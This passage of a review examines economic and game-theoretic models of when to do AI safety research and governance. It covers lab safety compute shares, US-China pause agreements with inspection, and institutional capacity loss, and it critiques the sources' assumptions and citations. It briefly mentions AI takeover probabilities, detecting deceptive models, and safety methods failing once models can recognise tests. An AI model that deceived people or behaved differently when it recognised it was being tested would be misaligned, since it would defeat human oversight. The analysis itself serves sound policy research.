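All these results depend on the assumption that what the lab learns about a weak model protects equally well against a much stronger one. This is the assumption that most needs testing, because under the early schedule the lab does most of its research on models far less capable than the dangerous ones. A method for detecting deception in a model at F = 0.1 may not work at F = 0.9.

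In the simplest test, knowledge decays by 10 percent a month. The extra knowledge from a 20 percent safety share then approaches a limit of 0.043/0.1 = 0.43, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. By month 15 it has reached 0.33, which cuts the hazard by about 28 percent instead of the 48 percent without decay.

Gan uses a different rule, in which knowledge loses value as capability advances rather than as time passes. Knowledge from F = 0 keeps half its value at F = 1. The table applies both rules to the 20 percent share.

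| What happens to knowledge | Start at month 0: cut at month 15 | Start at month 0: cut at month 18 | Start at month 12: cut at month 15 | Start at month 12: cut at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its full value | 48% | 54% | 12% | 23% |
| It loses half its value by F = 1 | 40% | 37% | 11% | 17% |
| It decays by 10% a month | 28% | 30% | 11% | 18% |

An early start remains better in every row, but by a smaller margin when there is decay. It gives four times the cut of a late start at month 15 with full retention, and less than three times with monthly decay.

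Gan's rule seems to describe why safety methods go out of date better than monthly decay does. Methods fail because the models have changed, and they change little in the first year, when capability rises only to 0.29. Monthly decay would discard most of that year's knowledge for no clear reason, although it would suit a lab whose experienced staff keep leaving. The two rules differ most during a pause in development, when monthly decay continues but Gan's rule removes no knowledge until capability rises again.

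Gan's rule has its own weak point for the early schedule, because the loss comes in the last three months, when the cut shrinks from 40 to 37 percent even though the lab keeps learning. Gan finds that with this loss and the danger otherwise unchanged, full speed leads to catastrophe in 87 percent of cases instead of 75. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent then lowers the probability by only 10 points, to 77 percent, compared with 17 points when knowledge lasts.

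*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests when a lab should do an extra year of safety research. The lab stops capability research for 12 months, moves the freed compute to safety research, and then follows its original path a year late.

| Productivity of safety research at F = 1 | Knowledge retained from F = 0 to F = 1 | Best month to start | Fall in probability, starting at once | Fall in probability, best start |
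|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at F = 0 | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at F = 0 | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only if later research is more productive and early knowledge fades. Even then, starting nine months later gains just three points. Losing knowledge has a much larger effect, a drop of 12 to 16 points depending on productivity and timing. A modeller who doubts that knowledge carries over should therefore first lower the expected benefit of safety research, and only then consider starting it later.

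The assumption could also fail in a way that neither rule captures. Both rules make knowledge fade smoothly, but a method might work well up to some level of capability and then stop working altogether, for instance once AI models can recognise the test. A year of early research would then reduce the hazard for most of the run but do nothing in the final weeks, when most of the hazard occurs. Simulating this would require a separate stock of knowledge for each range of capability.

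### Growth models in which safety effort comes later

Economists who study long-run growth seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that safety effort should start low and rise. The reason, according to Jones (2011) in *Life and Growth*, is that as people get richer, further consumption adds less and less to their well-being, while an extra year of life becomes more valuable because they can spend it in comfort.

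In one of Jones's cases, well-being in a year is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so a year of life is worth c − 1 times that year's consumption. That is three times yearly consumption at c = 4 and seven times at c = 8. A society that has doubled its income therefore wants to spend a larger fraction of it on staying alive. In Jones's model, researchers choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, and growing wealth shifts them towards saving lives. Jones writes in the NBER Reporter (2013) that data on research spending and patents suggest such a shift has taken place.

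Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same reasoning to catastrophes that would end civilisation. Each year, a planner decides what fraction x of possible consumption to keep and what to give up for safety. The yearly hazard is

δ · A^α · x^β

where A is the level of technology and δ a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so the hazard rises in line with technology, and giving up half of consumption cuts it to a quarter. Technology grows by 2 percent a year from a starting point that could represent 1949.

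The best policy in this simulation is to give up no consumption for safety for about 100 years. The hazard climbs to almost 0.2 percent a year, then falls as the planner gives up increasing amounts. In the long run, the hazard declines by 0.4 percent a year while consumption grows by 0.8 percent. In a 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner called the dangerous period a "time of perils", in which humanity can already destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the later change in policy a "pivot to safety".

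The century without safety effort results partly from the formula. The first small sacrifice lowers the hazard only modestly, so a poor society has no reason to make it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a slightly different formula would justify some effort from the beginning without changing the long-run result. The long-run result depends on extra consumption losing value fast enough. If it loses value more slowly, an eventual catastrophe is certain even under the best policy.

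In these models, early safety effort is low because people have more urgent uses for their money, so the models are not evidence that safety research works better when done later. The time scales also differ, since the planner compares living standards across centuries, while Gan's lab plans for 18 months.

The models' results differ partly because safety can be stored in some of them and not in others. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a sacrifice lowers the hazard only in the year the planner makes it, so effort should be greatest when the danger is. In Gan's model, the lab can build up protection in advance. But storage cannot be the whole explanation, because life-saving ideas also accumulate in Jones's model, and researchers there still turn to them late.

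Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions. One is that the danger ends after 18 months, so knowledge gained near the end has little left to protect against. If the danger continued afterwards, the early weighting would weaken but not reverse.

In the model, learning also depends on the share of compute used for safety research, not on the amount. A 5 percent share is eight times as much compute at month 18 as at month 0, yet it produces the same knowledge per month. This is a strong assumption, and it favours early safety research. If the part of learning that needs compute grew with the square root of the lab's total compute, the growth of compute would no longer favour early or late research. The difference also matters for real pledges. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. If total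 compute quadrupled in a year, as it does in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of the original amount would be 5 percent of the new total.

The remaining assumption is about how much customers value services. Gan's limit on lost services gives each unit of value the same weight at every date, and under the square root that value keeps growing quickly as compute and quality improve. In the growth models, by contrast, further consumption matters less as people get wealthier. Gan cites short-run estimates of how buyers of AI output respond to prices, which suggest that the value of additional services diminishes much faster than a square root implies. Gan uses these estimates to discuss who should pay for safety research, but they also bear on its timing. If value grew only with the logarithm of services, giving up late services would no longer lose much more value than giving up early ones, and the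 main reason for a higher safety share early on would disappear. The best share would then probably stay fairly level for most of the 18 months, since three quarters of the danger is still ahead at month 15. Buyers may respond more strongly to prices in the long run, which would bring the estimates closer to Gan's square root.

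## When waiting makes a measure weaker

In the lab model, safety knowledge builds up for as long as the lab works on it. Other things can also build up while a measure is delayed, such as a rival's computing power or the number of people who depend on a technology. A late measure has less time to work, and this buildup may also make it weaker than an early one.

### A pause agreement with a shrinking response window

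In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. The question comes from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan's model has a leader, which follows the same capability and hazard equations as the frontier lab, and a follower six months behind. The follower's capability F_B grows in two ways:

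dF_B/dt = own research + 0.106 · (F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that spreads from the leader to the follower. It closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to rely on its own much weaker research to close the rest, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

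During an agreed pause, both countries stop capability research but keep installing chips. The gap in capability stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute. After 24 months, the follower's own research would begin four times as fast as at the start of the pause, and it would catch up in 5.74 months. An inspectorate that needs ten months to discover cheating would detect a programme started on the first day before the follower caught up, but not one started a year later, when catching up takes only 8.61 months.

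Gan turns this response window into an end date by giving each outcome a value. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the rival does not respond in time. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in the race. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

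where p is the chance that the rival finds out in time. This chance has to be at least 32 percent. Deterrence does not need near-certain detection, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors make discoveries at random, averaging m per month, so the chance of at least one discovery in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32 percent, mw must be 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is therefore 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

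| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the agreement would then be worth less to each country than the race. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, which is the last date at which both countries would voluntarily keep to the agreement. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date:

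| Change | Last date |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
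| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never workable |

Each month of implementation delay shortens the agreement by about four months, because the delay takes a full month from the window, which shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. Gan lowers the catastrophe risk under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 percent, which raises the agreement's value to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat, both are willing to pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. When monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8, and the pause ends on schedule at month 36. From month 31.8, a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarts.

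The shrinking window is a problem because longer pauses reduce the risk more. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race. If both pause but continue safety research, it falls to 27 percent with a 12-month pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36 months. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first of them reaches F = 1. If the follower's development continues after that, the probability with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

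The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the outcome values for illustration and based them on milder risks than the scenario's own. Under the scenario's risks, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the agreement holds for only 0.1 months at the normal monitoring cost.

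Being overtaken during the pause may not matter. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that never responds, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches F = 1 first, at month 39.6. The window therefore limits the agreement only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before either side reaches F = 1. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, because it requires only that compute grows and the follower does some research.

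### Domestic rules that slow development late

Gan also tests rules that bind only the leader while the follower races. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly hazard at a set limit, and moves the freed compute into safety research. A research-model lag requires the leader to do its AI research with models that are a fixed number of months old. Without the follower, the ceiling would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, both rules raise the global probability.

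| Rule for the leader | Global probability | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Global probability if the follower continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research-model lag | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
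| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

The ceiling hardly restrains weak models, because their hazard is already low. It slows the leader near the end, when both countries have dangerous systems. This reduces the leader's own share of the risk, but it gives the follower time to catch up when capabilities are high, and the follower's safety knowledge grows only half as fast. Fixed compute shares slow the leader from the beginning, so much of the extra time passes while both countries' models are still weak.

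The increase in global risk depends on the assumption that the first arrival at F = 1 ends all danger. Under that assumption, a leader that finishes quickly cuts short the follower's most dangerous stage, and a rule that acts late removes that benefit. In the last column, where the follower continues, the lag lowers the global probability slightly and the ceiling leaves it at 99 percent, though a probability that high has almost no room to rise. Anyone who uses this result to argue against risk ceilings needs a reason to think that the winner would make the loser's AI safe.

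A late start can turn a useful measure into a harmful one even without a rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* covers a pause during which compute keeps growing. Suppose the pause lasts 12 months and doesn't change how much the lab knows about safety at each capability level. The pause adds risk because the lab keeps running its current model, and reduces risk because the extra compute later lets the lab pass through the more dangerous levels faster. These effects cancel out if the pause begins at month 12.8. Under the paper's equations, a pause at month 0 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, while the same pause at month 15 raises it to about 83 percent. By month 15, the model the lab keeps running is much more dangerous, and fewer levels remain for the lab to pass through quickly.

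The benefit of an early pause in this calculation depends on the assumption that training risk is proportional to speed, so that making the same progress faster adds no training risk. If risk rose more steeply than speed, the rush after the pause could make things worse. This is the usual worry about a "compute overhang", a store of unused computing power that developers put to work all at once.

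### Institutions that lose the ability to act

A government may also wait until it no longer has the people and skills to act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes institutions that chase visible crises, neglect prevention and hand a growing share of their decisions to AI. Human capacity C, the ability to challenge and change what AI systems recommend, follows

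C(t + 1) = C(t) · (1 − δD(t) − α)

where t is in years and D is the share of decisions that institutions leave to AI without human deliberation. Sahoo sets the rate of loss from delegation, δ, at 0.08, and the rate of loss from disuse, α, at 0.09. The second applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Delegation increases as capacity falls, and also when AI-run media make alarming events more prominent. The result is a reinforcing loop in which less capacity leads to more delegation, and more delegation to less capacity.

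Below some threshold, rebuilding capacity costs so much that institutions no longer attempt it. Sahoo reports how long various measures postpone this point of no return:

| Measures | Years until the point of no return |
|---|---|
| None | 18 ± 3 |
| Formal channels for challenging AI decisions, and minimum attention to high-impact problems | 25 ± 4 |
| Budgets for prevention that crises cannot drain | 38 ± 5 |
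| Protected budgets, decisions reserved for human deliberation, public forums on values, and barriers between economic, political and cultural systems | Not reached; capacity recovers |

A rough calculation shows how such figures can arise. Institutions that delegate everything and leave their capacity unused lose 17 percent of it a year and have 3.5 percent left after 18 years. Suppose 3.5 percent is the threshold. If protected budgets prevent all loss from disuse, the yearly loss falls to 8 percent and capacity reaches the threshold after 40 years, close to Sahoo's 38.

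In the same calculation, protected budgets gain 22 years if they begin at once, 11 years if they begin in year 9, and less than four if they begin in year 15. They gain nothing from year 18 onward, because the point of no return has passed. Real losses from waiting could be larger. Sahoo argues that a channel for challenging AI decisions needs people with the skill and standing to use it, so it is least effective when institutions most need it. A modeller could represent this by multiplying the channel's effect by C.

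The quantity in brackets in the equation never exceeds 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. It stays level only if institutions delegate nothing and keep using their skills. Any steady amount of delegation eventually drives capacity to zero. The recovery that Sahoo reports for the full package must therefore depend on something missing from the printed equation.

The obvious addition is training and hiring, which could restore a fraction r of the missing capacity each year:

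C(t + 1) = C(t) · (1 − loss) + r · (1 − C(t))

If capacity can recover at a rate r, it settles at r/(r + loss) instead of falling to zero. With an invented r of 0.05, it settles at 23 percent when the yearly loss is 17 percent, and at 38 percent when protected budgets reduce the loss to 8 percent. If the point of no return is at 30 percent, protected budgets now prevent it permanently, whereas in the original equation they only postponed it. Sahoo finds that the point of no return arrives after 8 to 50 years, depending on the assumed rates, and that ordinary measures never prevent it. The agreement between runs is weak evidence that such measures can't work, because all the runs use an equation in which capacity can only decline.

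Sahoo's evidence that lost capacity doesn't return comes from the US federal budget. Spending on prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and did not recover when the economy did. The paper also describes this as a fall from 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because it would put the whole 2007 budget at about 174 billion dollars. The percentages presumably refer to prevention and emergency spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are accurate, low spending may mean that Congress did not want to rebuild prevention, and a later Congress could decide otherwise.

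### Attention that moves elsewhere

Early action has a weakness too, because politicians may then consider the problem solved. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes this pattern in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. The paper draws on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

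Players form four teams. Two represent governments, typically the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn covers two years, so a US presidential election takes place every second turn. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Teams can keep their actions secret.

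In most games, companies progressed faster than governments could plan for, and governments mainly reacted to problems that earlier AI systems had caused. Sometimes a government took strong action on AI safety early, but its attention drifted to other goals in later turns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues infer that real governments might also become complacent after a decisive first step and return to the subject only after a serious accident.

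This pattern appeared in some games, but the paper doesn't report how many. The observation comes from three facilitators who helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also encourage the pattern. A government has only two policy actions per turn, so using one on AI safety halves what it can do elsewhere, and after an early success other issues may look more urgent. The designers also deliberately made companies race ahead of passive governments, so the slowness of policy is partly built into the game. The games are a good source of ideas for a model, but they can't be used to estimate how fast attention fades.

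When attention to a measure fades, starting early can prevent fewer incidents than starting late. In the earlier example of doubling incidents, the law prevented 300 incidents if it began in year 3 and 240 if it began in year 5. Now suppose that enforcement weakens, so that the law prevents 50 percent of incidents in its first year and 40, 30 and 20 percent in the next three. The early law then prevents only 164 incidents. The late law, fading at the same rate, prevents 208 because it is still close to full strength when incidents are most numerous. A government in this position would do best to start early and renew the effort later. A model can show the value of renewal only if it lets a measure weaken after it has begun, and most of the models described so far don't let a measure weaken once it has reached full strength.

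### Entrenchment and the case for acting early

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes him, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes this later difficulty to the groups that form around a technology. People and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and those who benefit from it obstruct later control. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the dilemma to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

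Early decisions by developers can have the same effect as early adoption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) calls the lasting traces of such decisions "foundational imprints" and gives the example of choosing whether to release a model's weights openly or offer the model only through a controlled service. Each option attracts different users and businesses, and a later law has to deal with the ones already there.

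Entrenchment needs a feedback loop in which adoption makes further adoption more attractive. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts such a loop from the economist Brian Arthur. In its model, people hand work to AI to save effort. Results may improve at first, but once adoption passes a certain level, errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. Each person still gains by delegating, so adoption continues while the overall result gets worse. Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma appear in this model, because the harm becomes noticeable only after many people rely on the technology.

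A modeller can roughly estimate the effect of delay from the S-curve that Kim uses for the spread of generative AI. If a design rule can influence only people who have not yet adopted the technology, it reaches half of all eventual users when it begins one year after the release of ChatGPT, 20 percent after two years and 6 percent after three. This assumption is extreme, since companies constantly update AI services and a rule can require them to change existing ones. It suits openly released models better, because nobody can recall the copies.

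Kolt and colleagues give a more general argument for early action. If a failure spreads from one connected system to the next, waiting multiplies the damage, while the burden of early precautions usually grows only additively. They therefore think regulators should sometimes act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator could tighten a safety standard after interim test results show a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final report.

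Growth alone does not make delay this costly. In the example of doubling incidents, a law that halves them does so just as well from year 5 as from year 3, and the two runs are identical from then on. The result is very different for a measure that stops further growth, as a quarantine is meant to do:

| Year | No measure | Growth stops from year 3 | Growth stops from year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
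| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 160 | 20 | 80 |
| 6 | 320 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 630 | 110 | 310 |

A two-year delay leaves four times as many incidents in every later year. The argument from complexity theory therefore applies most strongly to measures that contain the spread of a problem, such as a dangerous capability or a flaw that many systems share. It is weaker for measures like insurance or compensation, which deal with each harm separately.

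### Early rules based on little information

The case for waiting starts from the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, that nobody knows early on which risks are real. A rule against a risk that turns out not to be real has costs and no benefit. Critics of the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before anyone has proved a danger, object that regulators who follow it give up the gains from new technology without properly comparing costs and benefits.

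A small calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let p be the chance that a suspected danger is real, L the harm that an immediate rule would prevent if it is, and c the cost of the rule. After a wait, the regulator knows whether the danger is real and introduces the rule only if it is, but the rule then prevents only a share r of the harm. Acting now is worth pL − c on average, and waiting is worth p(rL − c). Acting now is better if

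pL(1 − r) > (1 − p)c

The left side is the loss from acting late if the danger is real, and the right side is the loss from acting early if it is not. Suppose the harm is ten times the cost of the rule. If the danger has a 20 percent chance of being real, the regulator should act now if waiting would reduce the rule's effect by more than 40 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, waiting is always better. But if the harm is a hundred times the cost, even a 5 percent chance justifies acting now when waiting would reduce the effect by more than 19 percent.

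The formula favours waiting in one respect, because it assumes that the wait settles the question. If the regulator learns nothing, waiting only weakens the rule. Climate economists have studied this trade-off for longer. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be best when knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. It also reports that studies using realistic climate numbers mostly favour acting early, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. That finding doesn't apply directly to AI, where knowledge and the technology may both change quickly and some harms are easier to undo than others.

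A regulator may even lack the information to tell whether a rule helps or harms. In the earlier example of a short race between AI developers, enforcing precautions helps the teams if the risk of disaster is 50 percent but not if it is 20 percent, and early on the regulator may not know which risk is the true one.

Early rules can also become entrenched. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that an early intervention may put a system on a path that later regulation struggles to correct. Its example is rules for high-risk AI that lead companies to split one decision among several smaller systems, each below the legal threshold. Small firms that cannot afford to do this leave the market, which strengthens the large ones. Repealing the rule would not bring the small firms back. This weakens the claim that the burdens of early action merely add up, because a badly designed rule may become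 harder to correct as companies adapt to it.

Both *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* and Kolt and colleagues recommend rules that regulators can revise as they learn. In the formula, a rule that is easy to withdraw has a lower c, which strengthens the case for acting now. But current frameworks rarely specify what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues note, for example, that it is unclear what information would lead the European Union to add a use of AI to its high-risk list or remove one. They see some advantage in leaving this open, because regulators can then respond to surprises. A rule that is easy to revise can also be easy for a new government to revoke, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the US executive order on AI of October 2023. A model of a provisional rule should therefore include some chance each year that a new government withdraws it for reasons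 unrelated to the evidence.

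## Justifying the length of the delays

Modellers usually take the length of a delay from a theory of how governments react, a rate reported in another field, or a forecaster's judgement. Few use records of how long responses to AI incidents have taken, because these records are scarce and hard to interpret.

### Theories of political attention

The simplest theory of delays comes from economics. In 1948 Milton Friedman divided the delay in economic policy into the time until officials recognise a need to act, the time until they act, and the time until the action has an effect. Together these lags make a fairly steady delay, which a modeller can represent as a chain of stages. Friedman later called the lags of monetary policy "long and variable", so a single fixed number is a simplification even in economics.

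This theory suits institutions that monitor their subject constantly and already have the power to act. A central bank can change interest rates at its next meeting, although prices may take a year or more to respond. A legislature deciding whether AI needs a law at all has no such routine. The main political science theories imply long inaction followed by a sudden response.

In 1972 Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". An event alarms the public about a problem that experts have known about for years, and people are briefly enthusiastic about solving it. Then they learn what a solution would require, lose interest and turn to something else, though agencies created during the enthusiasm often survive. If Downs is right, a slow decision may never be made, because the public loses interest first.

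In the earlier example of fading grievance, a parliament that acts only while grievance is above 0.8 has less than three months after an incident to pass a law. It passes one if officials take two months to establish that AI caused the incident, but not if they take four. The two extra months of recognition delay prevent the law, at least until the next incident, whereas in a chain of stages they would only postpone it by two months.

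Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, thinks this could easily happen with AI. A cyberattack planned with AI may look like the work of an unusually capable gang, and investigators may need years to trace an engineered pathogen. The opportunity for new policy comes with the harm and may have passed by the time anyone identifies the cause. Leicht also expects near-misses to attract little attention, and job losses may be too gradual to produce a single shock.

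Leicht also worries that the first big shock will concern a side issue, such as a deepfake that causes a stock-market panic. Politicians would then choose positions and draft laws with deepfakes in mind, and a later, more serious incident would change policy less. A model with only one kind of harm and one kind of regulation would count this as a fast response. To show the problem, it would need separate kinds of harm and a rule for which of them the law reduces.

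In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that institutions resist pressure for a long time and then change a great deal at once, a theory they call "punctuated equilibrium". Later work on public budgets found the same pattern, with many tiny yearly changes and a few enormous ones. A modeller can represent this with a stock of pressure that triggers change when it reaches a threshold. The delay after an incident then depends on how much pressure remains from earlier incidents, so the same incident might lead to a law within weeks in one run and to nothing in another.

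The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, uses the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of "policy windows", brief periods when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. Major change needs such a window and somebody ready to push a proposal through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem is pressing in 10 percent of months, a workable solution exists in 50 percent, and politics are favourable in 30 percent. If these conditions are independent, they coincide in 1.5 percent of months, and the average wait is 67 months. Keeping a draft law ready at all times would halve the wait to 33 months without parliament working any faster.

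If a policy window opens at a random time in each run, the average of many runs follows the same curve as a first-order delay, but in any single run the measure does nothing for a while and then starts. This variation between runs matters when harm is growing. Suppose incidents double every year, and the response comes after six months in half the runs and after 42 months in the other half, an average of two years. The incident rate when the response begins is then on average 6.4 times the starting rate, compared with four times if every run has a delay of exactly two years. A modeller who believes in policy windows should therefore draw the opening date at random in each run and report how widely the results vary.

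These theories help a modeller choose the form of the delay, but none of them gives its length. The form should probably depend on the measure, with steady lags for an agency using powers it already has and a threshold or random window for a new law or treaty.

### Sahoo's decay rates

A rate borrowed from another field is only as good as the match between the two fields. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, institutions lose up to 8 percent of their human capacity a year by delegating decisions to AI, and another 9 percent when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo supports these rates with figures attributed to a dozen works on outsourcing, organisational memory and individual skills.

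The figures come in different units. The last column below shows what each would mean if the loss continued for a year.

| What declines | Loss that Sahoo reports | Loss over a year |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy in correcting AI decisions | 10–15% a month | 72–86% |
| Cognitive skills without practice | 10–20% a month | 72–93% |
| Professional expertise | 5–15% a month | 46–86% |
| Technical capability of the US Department of Defense | 10–12% a year | 10–12% |
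| An organisation's capability after a change in a significant role | 10–15% per change | Depends on staff turnover |

Sahoo treats the monthly loss of accuracy in correcting AI as support for a yearly rate of 10 to 15 percent. The paper also scales monthly losses of skill to 8 to 12 percent a year, but a few lines later it converts 10 to 20 percent a month into 60 to 95 percent a year. The higher rate would greatly shorten the model's timetable. In the rough calculation used earlier, capacity falls to 3.5 percent, the assumed point of no return, after 18 years. At a loss of 10 percent a month, it would do so in less than three years.

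Some of the citations also look wrong. For the loss of cognitive skills, Sahoo cites a 2009 article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. For the effect of changes in significant roles, the source is *Feeding the beast*, a paper about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. The only source that matches the 8 percent exactly is a 1989 book said to document how much capability the UK Prison Service lost through privatisation, but Britain's first privately managed prison didn't open until 1992.

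The two rates could still be roughly right, but a modeller should treat them as guesses. Sahoo's sensitivity analysis varies them from 3 to 15 percent and from 2 to 15 percent, which does not cover the much faster losses that the monthly figures imply. Sahoo's list of things to measure is a better starting point. It includes how long policy experts stay in prevention-focused jobs and how often people challenge an AI recommendation. An agency that recorded these for several years could estimate its own rate.

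Sahoo also checks the model against US federal prevention spending, which fell from 150 to 92 billion dollars between 2007 and 2024, or about 2.8 percent a year. A loss of 8 percent a year would have left 36 billion dollars, and the full 17 percent would have left about 6 billion. If spending is a fair measure of capacity, capacity fell too slowly to fit the baseline rates, and the decline is closer to Sahoo's slowest scenario, in which institutions lose at most 5 percent a year.

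The comparison is also a weak test of the mechanism. Federal agencies delegated few decisions to AI during most of those years, so the decline must have had other causes. Any downward trend would have passed the test, whatever its cause. Sahoo acknowledges that one country over one period is not enough evidence and calls for comparisons across countries.

### Where Gan's 18 months and 75 percent come from

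Gan's scenario, in which a lab at full speed takes 18 months and runs a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by AI Futures Project. The group wrote it in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The post calls its proposals tentative and less polished than the group's earlier Plan A.

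The numbers appear in an explanation of one proposal, a legal limit on the risk that each company may create. Independent assessors would estimate that risk. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to align. Then, "for the sake of example", it imagines what the assessors might report:

- AI would take 1.5 years at full speed to go from fully automating coding to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
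- This would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.
- With the limit in force, the risk could fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

The 75 percent is therefore an illustrative estimate from hypothetical assessors. Gan is open about this, but the number now appears in several papers with derivations to three decimal places, where readers could easily mistake it for a research finding.

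In the blog post, the 40 percent is the result of a risk limit, under which companies might choose safer designs, monitor their models more closely or slow down. Gan instead assigns it to the 12-month pause that sets the productivity of safety research in the model, and labels this step a modelling assumption. All of Gan's results about when to do safety research therefore depend on a number that originally described a different policy.

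The follower country's figures also come from the AI Futures Project, which proposed that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan shows that, in a simplified version of the model, knowledge spreading from the leader must supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80 percent if it is six, and 58 percent if it is eight. When less of the follower's progress comes from the leader, its catch-up time falls faster during a pause.

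Gan also tests a scenario twice as long, with 36 months at full speed. Some results hardly change, and others change a lot:

| Result | 18 months at full speed | 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Last month at which the pause agreement holds | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Catastrophe probability with an agreed 24-month pause | 7% | 26% |
| Best month for the leader to begin a pause alone | 0 | 14.8 |
| Catastrophe probability with that pause | 29% | 49% |

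The date for the agreement is robust because it depends mainly on how fast compute grows and how much monitoring costs. The advice to pause immediately is much less robust because it holds in the short scenario but not in the long one.

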